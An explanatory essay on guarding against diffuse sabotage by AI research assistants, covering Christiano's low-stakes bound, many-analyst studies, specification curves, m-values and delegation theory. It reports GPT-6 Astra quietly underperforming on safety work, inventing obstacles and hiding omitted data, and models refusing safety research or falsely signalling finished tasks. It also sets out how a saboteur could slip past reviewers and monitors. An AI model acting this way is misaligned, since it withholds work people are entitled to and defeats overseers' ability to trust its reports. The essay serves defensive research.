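# Limiting an AI researcher's choices and splitting up its work to prevent diffuse sabotage

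## What diffuse sabotage is and why finished work is hard to judge

Diffuse sabotage is harm done through many small actions, none of which causes much damage or proves bad intent by itself. The idea matters most for AI systems that do research. These systems now do much of the technical work at the companies that build them. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, said in August 2026 that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code merged into its production codebases. Research involves many small decisions about what to measure, which data to leave out and when to stop. A system that biased many of these decisions in the same direction could change a study's conclusions, while a reviewer who looked at any one of them would find an ordinary judgement or mistake.

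Some defences look for bad intent, either in what an AI does or in the reasoning it writes before acting. Another approach limits how much the AI decides and splits up its work so that people can check the pieces. This approach acts only on the AI's choices and outputs, so it does not depend on anyone interpreting the AI's reasoning correctly.

### Decisive acts, sandbagging and honest error

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) defines sabotage broadly, as any case in which an AI with powerful access inside an organisation tampers with the organisation's systems or decisions in a way that raises the risk of a future catastrophe. This includes altering the results of safety research. Some of the pathways it lists depend on a decisive act, such as a model copying itself to an outside computer. Defenders can block such an act at a particular moment, and it leaves evidence that is hard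 to explain away. Diffuse sabotage has no decisive moment to block and leaves little evidence of that kind. However, no single action causes a disaster, so defenders have time and can miss some of the actions and still prevent one.

Sandbagging means deliberately performing below one's ability. Developers worry about it mainly in tests of dangerous capabilities. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that a model might hold back on such tests to improve its chances of deployment or to reduce monitoring. Sandbagging and diffuse sabotage can occur together or separately. An AI that quietly puts less effort into hundreds of safety experiments is doing both, which Anthropic calls "diffuse sandbagging". An AI that fails one capability test on purpose is only sandbagging. An AI can also commit diffuse sabotage without sandbagging, by using its full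 ability to pursue the wrong answer.

Honest error differs from both because it lacks intent. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) defines sabotage as deliberate actions that would lead a study to an incorrect main result, and excludes small or reasonable errors that don't change the result. This definition is clear, but intent isn't visible in finished work such as a spreadsheet. The pattern of errors helps somewhat, because scattered errors suggest unreliability, while errors that keep falling in the same direction suggest a systematic cause. But Kinne (2026) points out in *The Blind Spot in AI Safety* that the usual statistics for measuring this need a known correct answer for each task, which open-ended work seldom has. Even a clearly consistent direction would not prove bad intent, since a quirk of training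 can also push errors one way.

### An example: testing a training method for truthful reporting

Suppose a company asks an AI to test whether a training method makes a model report more truthfully on its own work. The company trains one copy of a model with the method and keeps another without it. Both copies do the same kind of coding tasks, and after each one they write a short summary of what they did, what failed and what they left unfinished. The AI researcher compares the summaries with the records of what happened, counts the misleading summaries, and reports whether the method helped. The company then decides whether to use the method on its next model.

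In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that these two models, which it released in November 2026, were more likely than their predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work.

This study requires many judgement calls. A summary that leaves out a failed test might be misleading or merely short, and a run that crashed halfway might or might not belong in the count. Competent people would disagree about such cases, and AI analysts working from the same data can reach opposite conclusions without any of them meaning to mislead. But if the AI researcher decides enough of these cases in the same direction, the company may adopt a method that does nothing. Its next model would then be less truthful than the company believes, and that model may well do the next round of research.

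### When small harms stay small

Paul Christiano, who helped to pioneer the training of AI from human feedback, has described the conditions under which people could tolerate small harms of this kind. He calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions and mind only how the system behaves on average over a long period. His formal version considers an AI that makes T decisions in a row and uses two further quantities:

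- ρ is a bound on the damage from one decision. It is the largest possible difference in expected value between two outputs the AI might give at some step, on the assumption that it behaves well at every later step.
- k is a delay. It is the number of decisions that go by before developers can retrain the AI on the results of a given one.

The target is for the total value to stay within O(ρk√T) of what an aligned system, one that does what its developers intend, would have achieved. O(ρk√T) means at most some fixed multiple of ρk√T.

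The target is useful because the permitted shortfall grows only with the square root of the number of decisions, T. Four times as many decisions only double the shortfall, so the permitted loss per decision shrinks towards zero. Suppose that the fixed multiple is 1, that each decision can lose at most one unit, and that retraining lags by k = 100 decisions. After 10,000 decisions the permitted shortfall is 100 × 100 = 10,000 units, the same as if every decision went as badly as possible. After a million decisions it is 100,000 units, a tenth of the worst case. Under these assumptions the bound is useful only once T exceeds k², so a long delay before correction greatly increases the number of decisions needed.

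Christiano thinks the target is attainable because the total loss is the sum of the losses at each step. Results from the theory of online learning, in which a system keeps updating as new data arrive, show that ordinary gradient-based training holds such a sum to the order of √T when the loss function is convex (roughly, bowl-shaped). Neural networks do not have convex loss functions, so Christiano offers the bound for them as a reasonable expectation, not a theorem.

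The argument also assumes that the training signal matches the true value of each output on average. If the people giving feedback cannot tell that a decision was slightly harmful, retraining does not correct it, and the loss can grow in proportion to T instead of √T. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that any large change would take thousands of tiny steps spread over many days. He argues that AI could still do great damage there if humans could not understand the steps.

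Research comes close to that world. A company runs a study because it does not know the answer, so it has no answer key for scoring the AI's choices. The effects of research choices also combine. In the truthful-reporting study, each borderline summary matters little, but they all feed into one figure, and the company acts on that figure once. If the study involves fifty such choices and nobody checks them until the end, all fifty fall within the delay, and the harm at stake is a wrong decision about the next model.

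### What real models have done

On November 4, 2026, OpenAI published *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, a study of GPT-6 Astra, then its flagship model. *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, an account of the study by the Chinese technology site IT之家, dates the discovery to August 20, when OpenAI researchers complained that Astra kept adding unnecessary prerequisites to safety work, dropping solutions that already worked and reporting obstacles that did not exist. One of them had made no progress for days on an evaluation of sabotage by models, but the project moved quickly after the researcher switched to a different model.

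To test whether the subject of the work made the difference, OpenAI built pairs of coding tasks with technically identical code. Only the variable names, function names, comments and documentation differed, so that one version looked like safety research and the other like research on making models more capable. Astra completed about 16 percent of the items on a hidden grading list under the capabilities framing and about 10 percent under the safety framing, or roughly 40 percent fewer. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap.

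OpenAI then removed the more visible forms of non-cooperation from the comparison, one after another, to see how much of the gap they explained. IT之家 gives the figures:

| Runs left in the comparison | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|
| All runs | 6 |
| Without open refusals | 5 |
| Also without runs whose reasoning stated a decision to withhold help | 4.7 |
| Also without runs whose reasoning contained even brief ethical doubt | 0.75 |

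Open refusals and stated decisions to withhold help therefore explain only about a fifth of the gap. The last row links the rest to ethical doubt but does not show that doubt caused the poor work, since the tasks that prompt doubt may also differ from the others in other ways.

The study also covered employees' everyday use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. According to results quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, Astra stated in its reasoning that it had decided to withhold help without telling the user in 0.25 percent of safety and alignment requests and 0.11 percent of capabilities requests. OpenAI treats the 0.25 percent figure as a possible lower bound, because most of the underperformance in the experiment came with no such statement. Astra openly refused more often, in 1.63 percent of safety and alignment requests and 0.56 percent of capabilities requests. In one case described by IT之家, Astra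 left out part of the data that a researcher had asked it to export and decided not to mention this in its summary. OpenAI's monitors for misaligned behaviour did not flag most of the sessions that had first worried its staff.

The cause of the behaviour is still unclear. The gap grew from almost nothing to 6 points during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for high-scoring behaviour. In some tests, one of the automatic graders used at that stage scored quiet underperformance higher than open refusal or complete work, but OpenAI could not establish that this grader was responsible. OpenAI also found that one fine-tuning dataset made the model more prone to invent permission limits, and that subtracting the dataset's effect from the finished model's weights closed the gap. Further experiments did not show that the dataset alone explained Astra's behaviour.

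Readers of the study disagreed about Astra's motives. In the exchanges that thezvi collects, Marcus Williams wrote that there was no evidence of strategic underperformance, and that a simpler explanation was that the model finds the tasks dubious but does not want to refuse outright. Instructions to be careful widened the gap by half, which supports this reading. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon likewise saw discomfort with work such as training models to get around safeguards, rather than a grand scheme. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, replied that an aligned model would tell the user it did not want to help. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute saw the surprise itself as the warning, because it suggested that developers do not know what is going on inside their models. OpenAI searched a large body of Astra's reasoning and found no sign of a strategic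 attempt to hide abilities, influence deployment or obstruct safety research, but it could not rule out motives that the reasoning never expressed.

Over-caution seems the most likely explanation on this evidence. But for someone designing a research workflow, much of the problem is the same whatever the cause. The researcher whose project stalled lost days and could easily have concluded that the method under study did not work. The model's general record would not have warned the researcher either, since OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra found it less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions.

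The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had already looked for research sabotage and found none. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, had four models act as research assistants in a simulated AI company: Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5. Another model played the user and simulated the software tools' responses. The team varied the purpose of the research, the activity, the degree of autonomy, and whether the model under study was the assistant itself. An automatic grader flagged a small share of the runs as sabotage. Staff read a sample of the flagged runs and judged every one a false alarm, mostly because the model had taken a poor step but justified it reasonably. They could not completely rule out that some were attempts at sabotage, but their best guess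 was that the models had misunderstood the scenario.

The institute did find that Sonnet 4.5 and the Opus 4.5 preview often refused to help with safety research whose aim they described as concerning, such as work to reduce a model's tendency to preserve itself. Astra may be reluctant for similar reasons, but when a model refuses openly, the researcher at least knows that the work has not been done. This difference was smaller when the models worked alone, because both often used the tool that signals a finished task without having attempted the task.

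Souly and colleagues call their result initial evidence and caution that a model might sabotage research only when it is confident that nobody will notice. Some of these models suspected a test. When reasoning before answering, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that possibility in 36.3 percent of cases and the Opus 4.5 preview in 17.1 percent. All four models are also older than Astra. Since OpenAI's gap was absent in GPT-5.6 Sol and present in its successor, a clean result for one model is weak evidence about the next. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, however, describe simulations in which leading models did covertly change code and mislabel transcripts to influence what happened later.

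In February 2026, Anthropic rated the risk from high-stakes sabotage by its models as "very low but not negligible". In August it raised its rating for misalignment to "low", according to ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ*. The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) claims that catastrophic harm from diffuse sandbagging "is likely to be mitigated" when the cause is misalignment that Anthropic already knows about or that appears only in certain contexts.

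The support for that claim is thin. In less than a page, Anthropic argues only that sandbagging is unlikely to cause a catastrophe by itself and that the company might catch it. For other reversible threats, it argues more fully, over about six pages, that a misaligned model would probably try more than once, that many of its attempts would be monitored, and that staff would notice at least one and respond. Anthropic rightly leaves diffuse sandbagging out of that argument, because noticing one instance helps only if it looks like misconduct.

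METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, did a light review of this part of the report. According to thezvi in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the methodology but agreed that the risk is low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, state that they worked only from the report itself and that Anthropic could have vetoed publication but redacted nothing.

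### Acting before the work is finished

A finished study shows the choices its author made but reveals little about the ones the author passed over. A reviewer can check whether each choice was defensible, but in a diffusely sabotaged study every choice may be. Shenoy and colleagues found that reviewers of finished projects often could not tell sabotaged research from honest research. A company that wants to rely on an AI's research therefore has reason to restrict the work while it is under way, which it can do in three ways.

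The company can limit an AI's discretion, which is the set of choices the AI may settle by its own judgement while doing a task. In research, the most important of these are researcher degrees of freedom, the defensible choices in a study that can change its result, such as what data to exclude or which test to run. The company can make some of these choices itself. It can also require preregistration, which means recording the hypothesis, methods and analysis before anyone can see the results. In the truthful-reporting study, the company might write down what counts as a misleading summary before either copy of the model has produced a summary.

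Decomposition splits a task into subtasks with stated inputs and outputs, so that people or other systems can do and check each one separately. For example, one AI might collect summaries and another might judge them without knowing which copy of the model wrote each one.

An intermediate artifact is something produced on the way to the final result that others can inspect, such as a log, dataset, test or proof. If the AI has to submit every summary with the record of the task it summarizes, the company can recount the misleading summaries itself.

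These restrictions correspond loosely to the parts of Christiano's setting. Taking choices away from the AI gives it fewer chances to do harm, and taking away the most important ones reduces the damage that any remaining choice can do. Smaller tasks shorten the delay before someone can step in. Verifiable artifacts help with scoring, on which the whole argument depends, but an AI can still follow every rule while holding back effort.

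Checks also leave a specification gap, the difference between what a check shows and what the people relying on it need to know. Recounting the summaries can show that the AI counted correctly, but the company needs to know whether the trained model will report truthfully on its work after release. That work may be very different from the coding tasks in the study.

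## List the AI's choices and measure how far they move the result

A company that wants to limit an AI's discretion first has to know what the AI would be deciding. It can find out by listing every choice in the study before work begins, from the selection of data to the wording of the conclusion. For the truthful-reporting study, the list might contain twelve choices, each with three options that a competent researcher could defend:

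| Stage | Choice | Defensible options |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Coding tasks | Past customer tasks; a public benchmark; newly written tasks |
| Data | Runs per task | One; five; as many as the budget allows |
| Baseline | Comparison copy | No extra training; the same amount of unrelated training; an instruction to be truthful |
| Exclusions | Crashed runs | Drop them; keep them; run them again |
| Exclusions | Very short summaries | Drop them; keep them; analyse them separately |
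| Measurement | Meaning of "misleading" | False statements only; also omitted failures; also omitted unfinished work |
| Measurement | Judge | People; one AI model; a majority of three models |
| Measurement | Borderline summaries | Count as misleading; count as truthful; count as half |
| Statistics | Unit to count | Summary; task; single statement |
| Statistics | Task difficulty | Ignore it; compare within difficulty groups; adjust for it in a regression |
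| Reporting | Headline figure | Difference in percentage points; relative reduction; result on the hardest tasks |
| Reporting | Rule for saying the method helped | Any statistically significant gain; a gain of 5 points; a gain of 10 points |

The entries have to be concrete, because nobody can test or fix one as vague as "data cleaning". In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) had an AI agent list the choices behind ten published papers and required it to tie every option to a named variable or file. The agent listed 10 to 28 decisions per paper, with 138 to 266 options in all.

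Data preparation is easy to overlook because much of it looks routine. In *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, Cui and Alexander (2026) asked six models to analyse reappointments to public posts in the Canadian province of New Brunswick, making 480 attempts in total. They gave the models no belief to defend. Even runs with identical settings produced different estimates, which fell into distinct clusters. The differences arose mainly before the statistical analysis, in how the models sorted records, handled missing values and chose which records to include. Most runs found no significant relationship, but a few did.

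The list should also include the rules for reporting results. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026), researchers prompted Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to select results that supported the hypothesis. Its numerical estimates stayed essentially the same, but the share of runs that declared the hypothesis supported rose from 10 to 90 percent. A company that specified all the statistical choices but let the AI write the conclusion would not have prevented this.

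The AI that will do the study should not write the list alone. In another experiment by Gao and Xiao, all 150 AI agents chose to fit a trend line, while 58 percent of the human teams in a similar earlier project had measured relative change. The wording of the instructions may explain part of this difference. When a second company's model repeated the assessment of the ten papers, its list for one of them lacked a control that the first model had put in every analysis. That paper's conclusion then held in 46 percent of the second model's analyses, compared with 10 percent of the first model's. Gao and Xiao therefore recommend combining lists from several models.

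### Why the number of routes misleads

If a study involves twelve choices with three options each, there are 3¹² = 531,441 ways to run it. If the company fixes nine of the choices, only 3³ = 27 ways remain. But the number of ways to run the study is a poor guide to how far the AI can move the result, because many choices barely change it.

Suppose that the meaning of "misleading" can move the measured benefit by up to 8 percentage points, that each of the other eleven choices can move it by up to half a point, and that the effects simply add up. If the company fixes only the meaning of "misleading", the AI still has 177,147 routes but can move the result by at most 5.5 points. Leaving that choice and two others open gives the AI only 27 routes but lets it move the result by up to 9 points. The small choices still matter, because eleven half-point shifts in the same direction could decide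 whether the company adopts the method.

With real data, the influence of different choices can be even more uneven. Gao and Xiao's 150 agents tested six hypotheses about ten years of trading in a fund that tracks the S&P 500. For the hypothesis about trading volume, the choice between measuring volume in dollars and in shares explained 95 percent of the variance in the agents' estimates. The typical agent that counted dollars found that volume rose by 6.1 percent a year, while the typical agent that counted shares found that it fell by 4.6 percent. The middle half of all the estimates spanned 10.69 percentage points, compared with at most 0.25 among agents that used the same measure.

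Other hypotheses had no such dominant choice. For one measure of trading costs, the most influential choice explained only 14 percent of the variance. A designer therefore has to measure the choices' effects on the result, both individually and in combination.

### Measuring the effect of each choice

Researchers first measured these effects in human analysts. In a many-analyst study, several teams independently analyse the same data to answer the same question. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu recount a well-known example in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026). Raphael Silberzahn and colleagues asked 29 teams whether soccer referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty teams found significant evidence of bias and nine did not.

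Such examples might overstate the problem, since organisers may pick questions on which they expect disagreement. Aczel, Szaszi and Clelland (2026), in *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, avoided this by using a stratified random sample of 100 published studies. At least five analysts re-examined one claim from each study, producing 504 reanalyses. Only 34 percent of the reanalyses gave the same effect size as the original, within a narrow tolerance, but 74 percent reached the same conclusion. Another 24 percent found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2 percent found the opposite. Analysts who rated their own statistical expertise more highly did not get results closer to the original.

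All the analysts agreed with the original conclusion for nearly half of the experiments but less than a third of the observational studies. This is mildly encouraging for the truthful-reporting study, which is an experiment. Because honest analysts differ this often, an AI's disagreement with a human analyst is weak evidence of sabotage.

A specification curve shows which choices cause the differences between estimates. The analyst runs every reasonable specification (one complete set of choices), sorts the estimates from lowest to highest and plots them as a curve. A grid beneath the curve shows which options produced each estimate. A choice probably matters if one of its options appears almost only at the high end, and probably matters little if its options are scattered evenly along the curve.

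Gao and Xiao built a system of AI agents that does this for a published paper:

1. One agent reproduces the paper's main estimates.
2. Another lists the possible choices and their options.
3. A separate agent rates each option as valid, questionable or invalid. A valid option has to address the same claim, suit the design of the study and not duplicate another option. This agent also selects the test of statistical significance before any of the new estimates exist.
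4. A further agent writes a program that runs combinations of the most important choices, usually 100 to 250 of them, with the rest held at a default.
5. A reviewing agent checks the program and sends it back if it finds a serious error.

They then calculated how often the paper's conclusion held, with the effect in its published direction and statistically significant. They measured a choice's importance by its invalidation rate, the difference in how often the conclusion held between the choice's most and least favourable options. In one paper, the conclusion held in 58 percent of specifications with the published definition of the outcome and in 2 percent with an alternative, an invalidation rate of 56 percentage points. In two of the ten papers, the conclusion never held. In each of the other eight, the most important choice had an invalidation rate of at least 15 points. The published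 texts did not mention many of the most consequential choices. The median cost was $56 per paper.

The validity ratings are the weakest part of the method. A model from a second company agreed with the first model's ratings on only 66 percent of the options both had listed. Accepting doubtful options as valid is risky, because *Agentic Path Maps* (2026) warns that a large number of alternatives, or poorly justified ones, can hide a real effect. For the truthful-reporting study, people should settle disputed ratings before they see which option favours the training method.

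Listing the options and running each one is also safer than letting copies of an AI choose freely and measuring how much their results differ. If every copy prefers the same option, the results can agree even when the choice matters. When Gao and Xiao repeated the trading experiment with 35 agents based on OpenAI's models, 34 of them measured volume in shares. The spread of results fell from 10.7 to 1.7 points, although the choice between dollars and shares mattered as much as before.

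### How analysts with assigned beliefs used their freedom

A specification curve shows how far the choices could move a result. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) tested how an AI makes those choices when it leans towards an answer. It used four questions on which human researchers disagree: how immigration affects public support for welfare, how coffee affects health, how social media affects teenagers' mental health, and how the balance between two groups of gut bacteria affects body mass index.

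For each question, they wrote two opposing beliefs based on real positions in the literature and gave each belief to 20 separate agents. All the agents used Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Agents working on the same question had the same data and the same instruction to analyse it rigorously. None was told to distort the analysis or reach a particular result.

Each agent worked for ten rounds and fitted ten statistical models per round, recording its code, results and reasons. It could use everything it had seen so far to plan the next round. At the end it chose one of its 100 models as its main finding.

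Given the same data, agents with anti-immigration beliefs tended to report that immigration reduces support for welfare, while those with pro-immigration beliefs tended to report that it increases support. Their estimates of the change in support for each percentage-point rise in the immigrant share differed by 2 percentage points on average. Miao and colleagues also shuffled the immigration figures among countries and survey years, which removed any real relationship. The estimates still differed by 0.8 points, a gap that the data could not have caused.

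Reviewers accepted most of the work. An AI reviewer built on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found no major methodological error in 137 of the 160 final reports (86 percent), and the results above come only from those reports. People with doctoral-level training in statistics then judged 40 of the reports, with three reviewers for each. At least two of the three accepted 31 of the 40 (78 percent). These human verdicts were not very reliable, since agreement between reviewers was only 0.30 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The AI reviewer passed reports from the two opposing sides at similar rates, so neither side's reports appeared to be of lower quality.

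Both the AI and the human reviewers saw a summary of the chosen analysis, much like the account in a published paper, but not the other 99 models.

#### Exploration and selection

The gap between opposing agents was close to zero in the first round. It grew over the ten rounds as the agents tried different kinds of analysis, which Miao and colleagues call "exploration". It grew again when each agent chose the final model to report, which they call "selection". Both contributed substantially to the gap on all four questions.

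The agents' written reasoning shows that, as they explored, they raised doubts more readily about results they disliked. For example, two agents on opposite sides of the immigration question found nearly the same small negative effect in a simple model. The anti-immigration agent treated it as a consistent finding, while the pro-immigration agent suspected that differences between countries had distorted the estimate and planned to adjust for them. Either response would be reasonable by itself.

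The agents also favoured measures that supported their position. Pro-immigration agents had about twice the odds of using yearly migration, which tended to give positive results. Analyses based on the number of immigrants already living in a country tended to give negative ones.

Miao and colleagues then had every agent estimate the same quantity, the average effect of a country's existing immigrant population on a combined score for welfare support. This took away the choice of outcome and immigration measure. The gap between the two sides remained, because the agents could still choose the sample, the control variables and the statistical method. In the truthful-reporting study, a fixed definition of "misleading" would likewise leave the AI free to decide which runs to drop and how to adjust for difficulty.

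The experiment left a lot of room for bias. Every agent had to try 100 models and vary them along seven dimensions, and the instructions for each round told it to recall its perspective on the question. A shorter task without these reminders might produce a smaller gap. The near-zero gap in round one also suggests that choosing the analysis before the AI can see each option's result, as preregistration requires, could reduce the bias.

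Miao and colleagues compare their agents with human teams who had analysed the same immigration data. The human teams' gap was 2.8 points, and the agents' gap was 72 percent as large. The human figure comes from *Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (Borjas and Breznau, 2026), which studied 158 researchers in 71 teams. But *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding* (Auspurg and Brüderl, 2026) found that a coding error had effectively excluded 80 results from four teams that contradicted the pattern. After the error was corrected, the human effect was no longer statistically significant. This makes the comparison with people doubtful, but it doesn't affect the gap measured between the AI agents.

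### The m-value and the Agentic Bootstrap

If reviewers cannot find a fault in the chosen analysis, they can still ask how unusual its result is among the analyses that the AI could have chosen. Miao and colleagues propose a measure of this, the m-value, short for "multiverse value". It resembles the p-value, which measures how surprising a result would be across repeated samples of data if there were no real effect. The p-value keeps the analysis fixed and imagines different data, while the m-value keeps the data fixed and varies the analysis:

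m(t₀; Π) = 2 × min{ Pr[T(D, A) ≤ t₀], Pr[T(D, A) ≥ t₀] }

- D is the data.
- A is one complete set of analytical choices, drawn at random from Π.
- Π is a distribution over analyses without major errors, which describes how likely an analyst is to choose each one.
- T(D, A) is the result of applying A to D, such as an estimated effect.
- t₀ is the result that the analyst reported.

The m-value is twice the smaller of two shares, the share of analyses with results at least as high as the reported one and the share with results at least as low. Suppose the AI in the truthful-reporting study reports a 12-point fall in misleading summaries, and 15 of 1,000 acceptable analyses find a fall at least that large. The m-value is then 2 × 15/1,000 = 0.03. If analysts picked their analyses at random from Π, only 5 percent of reports would have an m-value below 0.05.

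Nobody knows Π exactly, so Miao and colleagues estimate it with a procedure they call the Agentic Bootstrap:

1. A language model writes descriptions of several analysts with opposing beliefs about the question, and one analyst with no stated belief.
2. Several independent agents play each analyst. They log every analysis they try as well as the one they prefer.
3. Other agents criticise and revise each analysis, and an independent reviewer rejects any that still has a major error.
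4. The results that remain form the estimate of Π. The range that holds the central 95 percent of them is the Agentic Bootstrap interval.
5. The m-value of a reported result follows from its position among these results.

For the immigration question, 60 agents produced about 6,000 analyses at a total cost of about $100, and 4,392 of them passed review. Seventy-one percent of the analyses gave a negative effect and the rest a positive one. The interval for the size of the effect was 2.8 times as wide as the average confidence interval of a single analysis, so the choice of analysis created more uncertainty than survey sampling did.

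The m-value exposes only results that are extreme compared with the alternatives, so when the alternatives disagree widely, a saboteur can choose among them without standing out. The researchers also expressed each result as a Z-statistic, which is the estimate divided by its standard error. Values below about −2 or above about 2 usually count as statistically significant. The Agentic Bootstrap interval ran from −5.3 to 2.9, so an agent could have reported a significant effect in either direction and still have had an m-value above 0.05. The width of the interval is therefore more useful to a workflow designer than the m-value, because it shows how far the AI could move the result while staying within the ordinary range.

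A low m-value isn't proof of misconduct either, since the best analysis may be unusual. Miao and colleagues calculated m-values for 897 analyses by human teams, and 13.5 percent were below 0.05, nearly three times the expected share. They consider this consistent with selective reporting. But about a fifth of the human analyses used types of model that the agents never tried, and Gao and Xiao's agents also explored a narrower range of methods than people do. Some of the human results may look extreme only because the agents' range was too narrow.

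### Beliefs, instructions and a written specification

In a larger experiment of almost 5,000 runs, Bertran and colleagues found that a belief alone had only a modest effect. They used four models and three datasets: the one on soccer referees, a trial of how AI assistance affects programmers' speed, and surveys of American voters. In every case, they fixed the quantity to estimate.

Each run used one of five sets of instructions. One was neutral, one described the hypothesis as probably false, and one described it as true. A fourth told the AI to search for the strongest defensible support. The fifth was the closest to sabotage, because it told the AI to maximise the evidence by any means and keep this aim out of its report.

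In the voter surveys, support for the hypothesis was 34 percentage points higher under the fifth set of instructions than under the sceptical set. The difference was 66 points in the programming trial. Most of the shift came from the instructions to search for support, and the sceptical and convinced analysts differed much less.

This result conflicts less with that of Miao and colleagues than it first appears. Their opposing agents also began close together, then moved apart over ten rounds in which they saw the results of earlier models. Repeated searching may turn a mild preference into a large difference. But the two experiments also differ in other ways, and neither isolates the effect of the number of rounds.

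Bertran and colleagues also had an AI auditor read the full record of each run, including the code and intermediate results. It rejected 57 percent of the runs under the fifth set of instructions and 23 percent of those under the neutral instructions. These rejections narrowed the differences but did not remove them. The auditor evidently caught much of the aggressive searching, which a summary of the chosen analysis would not have revealed, but 43 percent of the runs with a concealed aim still passed.

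Finally, the researchers gave AI analysts the written specification of one human team from the soccer study and let them depart from it where they thought this was justified. Their estimates clustered around the team's original estimate, and the choices the team had left unwritten did not change the conclusion. So a detailed specification can leave little room for variation. But the test covered only one specification for one dataset, and it does not show how well a written plan would constrain an AI that wanted a different answer.

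### Peer review and agreement between AIs

A company may not be able to avoid all this by having several AIs review one another's work until they agree. In Gao and Xiao's trading experiment, two AI reviewers commented on each of the 150 agents' reports, and the agents then revised their work. Forty-two percent of the agents changed how they measured something, but the spread of estimates changed by less than 11 percent for every hypothesis. Across all six hypotheses, 28 percent of the estimates moved towards the median and 36 percent moved away from it.

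The agents then read the five reports with the highest ratings and revised again. The spread shrank by 80 to 99 percent among agents whose measures converged, but much of that agreement came from copying. On trading volume, 87 percent of the agents that had counted dollars switched to counting shares, while 68 percent of those that had counted shares switched to dollars. Gao and Xiao found no analytical reason for these switches.

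Agreement between AIs is therefore useful evidence only if they worked separately. In early trials without isolation, some agents found and copied other agents' files. If an AI with a hidden aim wrote one of the highly rated reports, other AIs might copy its choices without sharing the aim. Separation does not remove a preference that all copies of a model share, so a company that compares independent analyses should use more than one model.

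### From assigned beliefs to hidden aims

Researchers gave the AI analysts in these experiments their beliefs and aims through written instructions, as a stand-in for a model that has acquired a hidden aim in training. The experiments show that a biased analyst can move a result a long way while producing work that passes review, but they did not test how likely a real model is to have such a bias or whether it would act on one.

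A real saboteur might be less effective. It might use only a few of its opportunities for fear of detection, and some tasks would offer it no clear direction in which to push. It might also be harder to catch. The agents studied by Miao and colleagues recorded every model they tried, as instructed, but a saboteur could leave trials out of the log. It might also need few trials. Miao and colleagues trained a simple program to predict whether an analysis would give a positive result, using only the choices made in it. Given one positive and one negative analysis, the program ranked the positive one higher about 92 percent of the time. An AI that could make similar predictions might pick a favourable analysis at the start, without a search that would look suspicious.

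The experiments also cover only part of what an AI researcher does. In each, the analysts received finished data, whereas the AI in the truthful-reporting study would help select the tasks, run the models and collect the summaries. None of the experiments measured poor effort of the kind OpenAI found in GPT-6 Astra.

Cost also limits what a company can measure. Once it has the summaries, it can cheaply recount them under a different definition. But it has to run the models again, and perhaps train another one, to find out how much the choice of tasks or comparison copy matters. It may be able to afford only a few small trials of this kind, and if those are inconclusive, it is safer to assume that the choice matters.

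## Decide which choices to take away

Once a company knows how much each choice can change the result, it must decide which ones to leave to the AI. Setting all of them in advance would leave no room for biased choices, but it would also waste what the AI learns during the work. An AI that has read thousands of task records may know better than its managers why some runs crashed and whether to count them. Economists have studied this trade-off since about 1980, when Bengt Holmstrom wrote *On The Theory of Delegation*.

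In economics, the principal sets the rules and the agent acts. The agent knows something the principal does not, but also has its own aims. Alonso and Matouschek (2008), in *Optimal delegation*, study a principal who cannot correct for those aims by paying for good decisions. The principal can only choose which decisions to permit, and the agent then picks its favourite from those. If the two sides' preferences are close enough, the principal does best by permitting an unbroken range of decisions.

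### A worked example with a biased agent

Suppose the right action is a number θ that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The agent can see θ, but the principal cannot. The principal's loss is the squared distance between the action and θ. The agent wants the action to be θ + b, where b is its bias. In a study, the action might be how strictly to exclude doubtful data, and b would measure how much stricter the agent wants to be than the data justify.

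The principal could use one of these rules:

- **Full discretion.** The agent always chooses θ + b, so the loss is b².
- **A fixed action.** The principal always uses 1/2, the best guess without the agent's information. The expected loss is the variance of θ, which is 1/12, or about 0.083.
- **A ceiling at 1 − b.** The agent may choose anything up to 1 − b. When θ is below 1 − 2b, the agent gets what it wants and the loss is b². When θ is higher, the agent chooses the ceiling, and these cases contribute 2b³/3 to the expected loss. The total is b²(1 − 2b) + 2b³/3 = b² − 4b³/3, for b up to 1/2.

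The ceiling should be 1 − b because that is the average value of θ when the ceiling limits the agent. With b = 0.1, the ceiling is 0.9 and limits the agent when θ is between 0.8 and 1.

| Bias b | Full discretion | Fixed at 1/2 | Ceiling at 1 − b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.083 | 0.009 |
| 0.3 | 0.090 | 0.083 | 0.054 |
| 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.083 | 0.083 |

When the bias is small, the agent's information reduces the loss far more than its bias increases it, and fixing the action multiplies the loss by eight. At b = 0.3, full discretion is slightly worse than a fixed action, but the ceiling still reduces the loss by about a third compared with the fixed action. At b = 0.5, the ceiling falls to 1/2. The agent never wants less than that, so it always chooses the ceiling, and the rule is equivalent to a fixed action.

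### Menus and defaults

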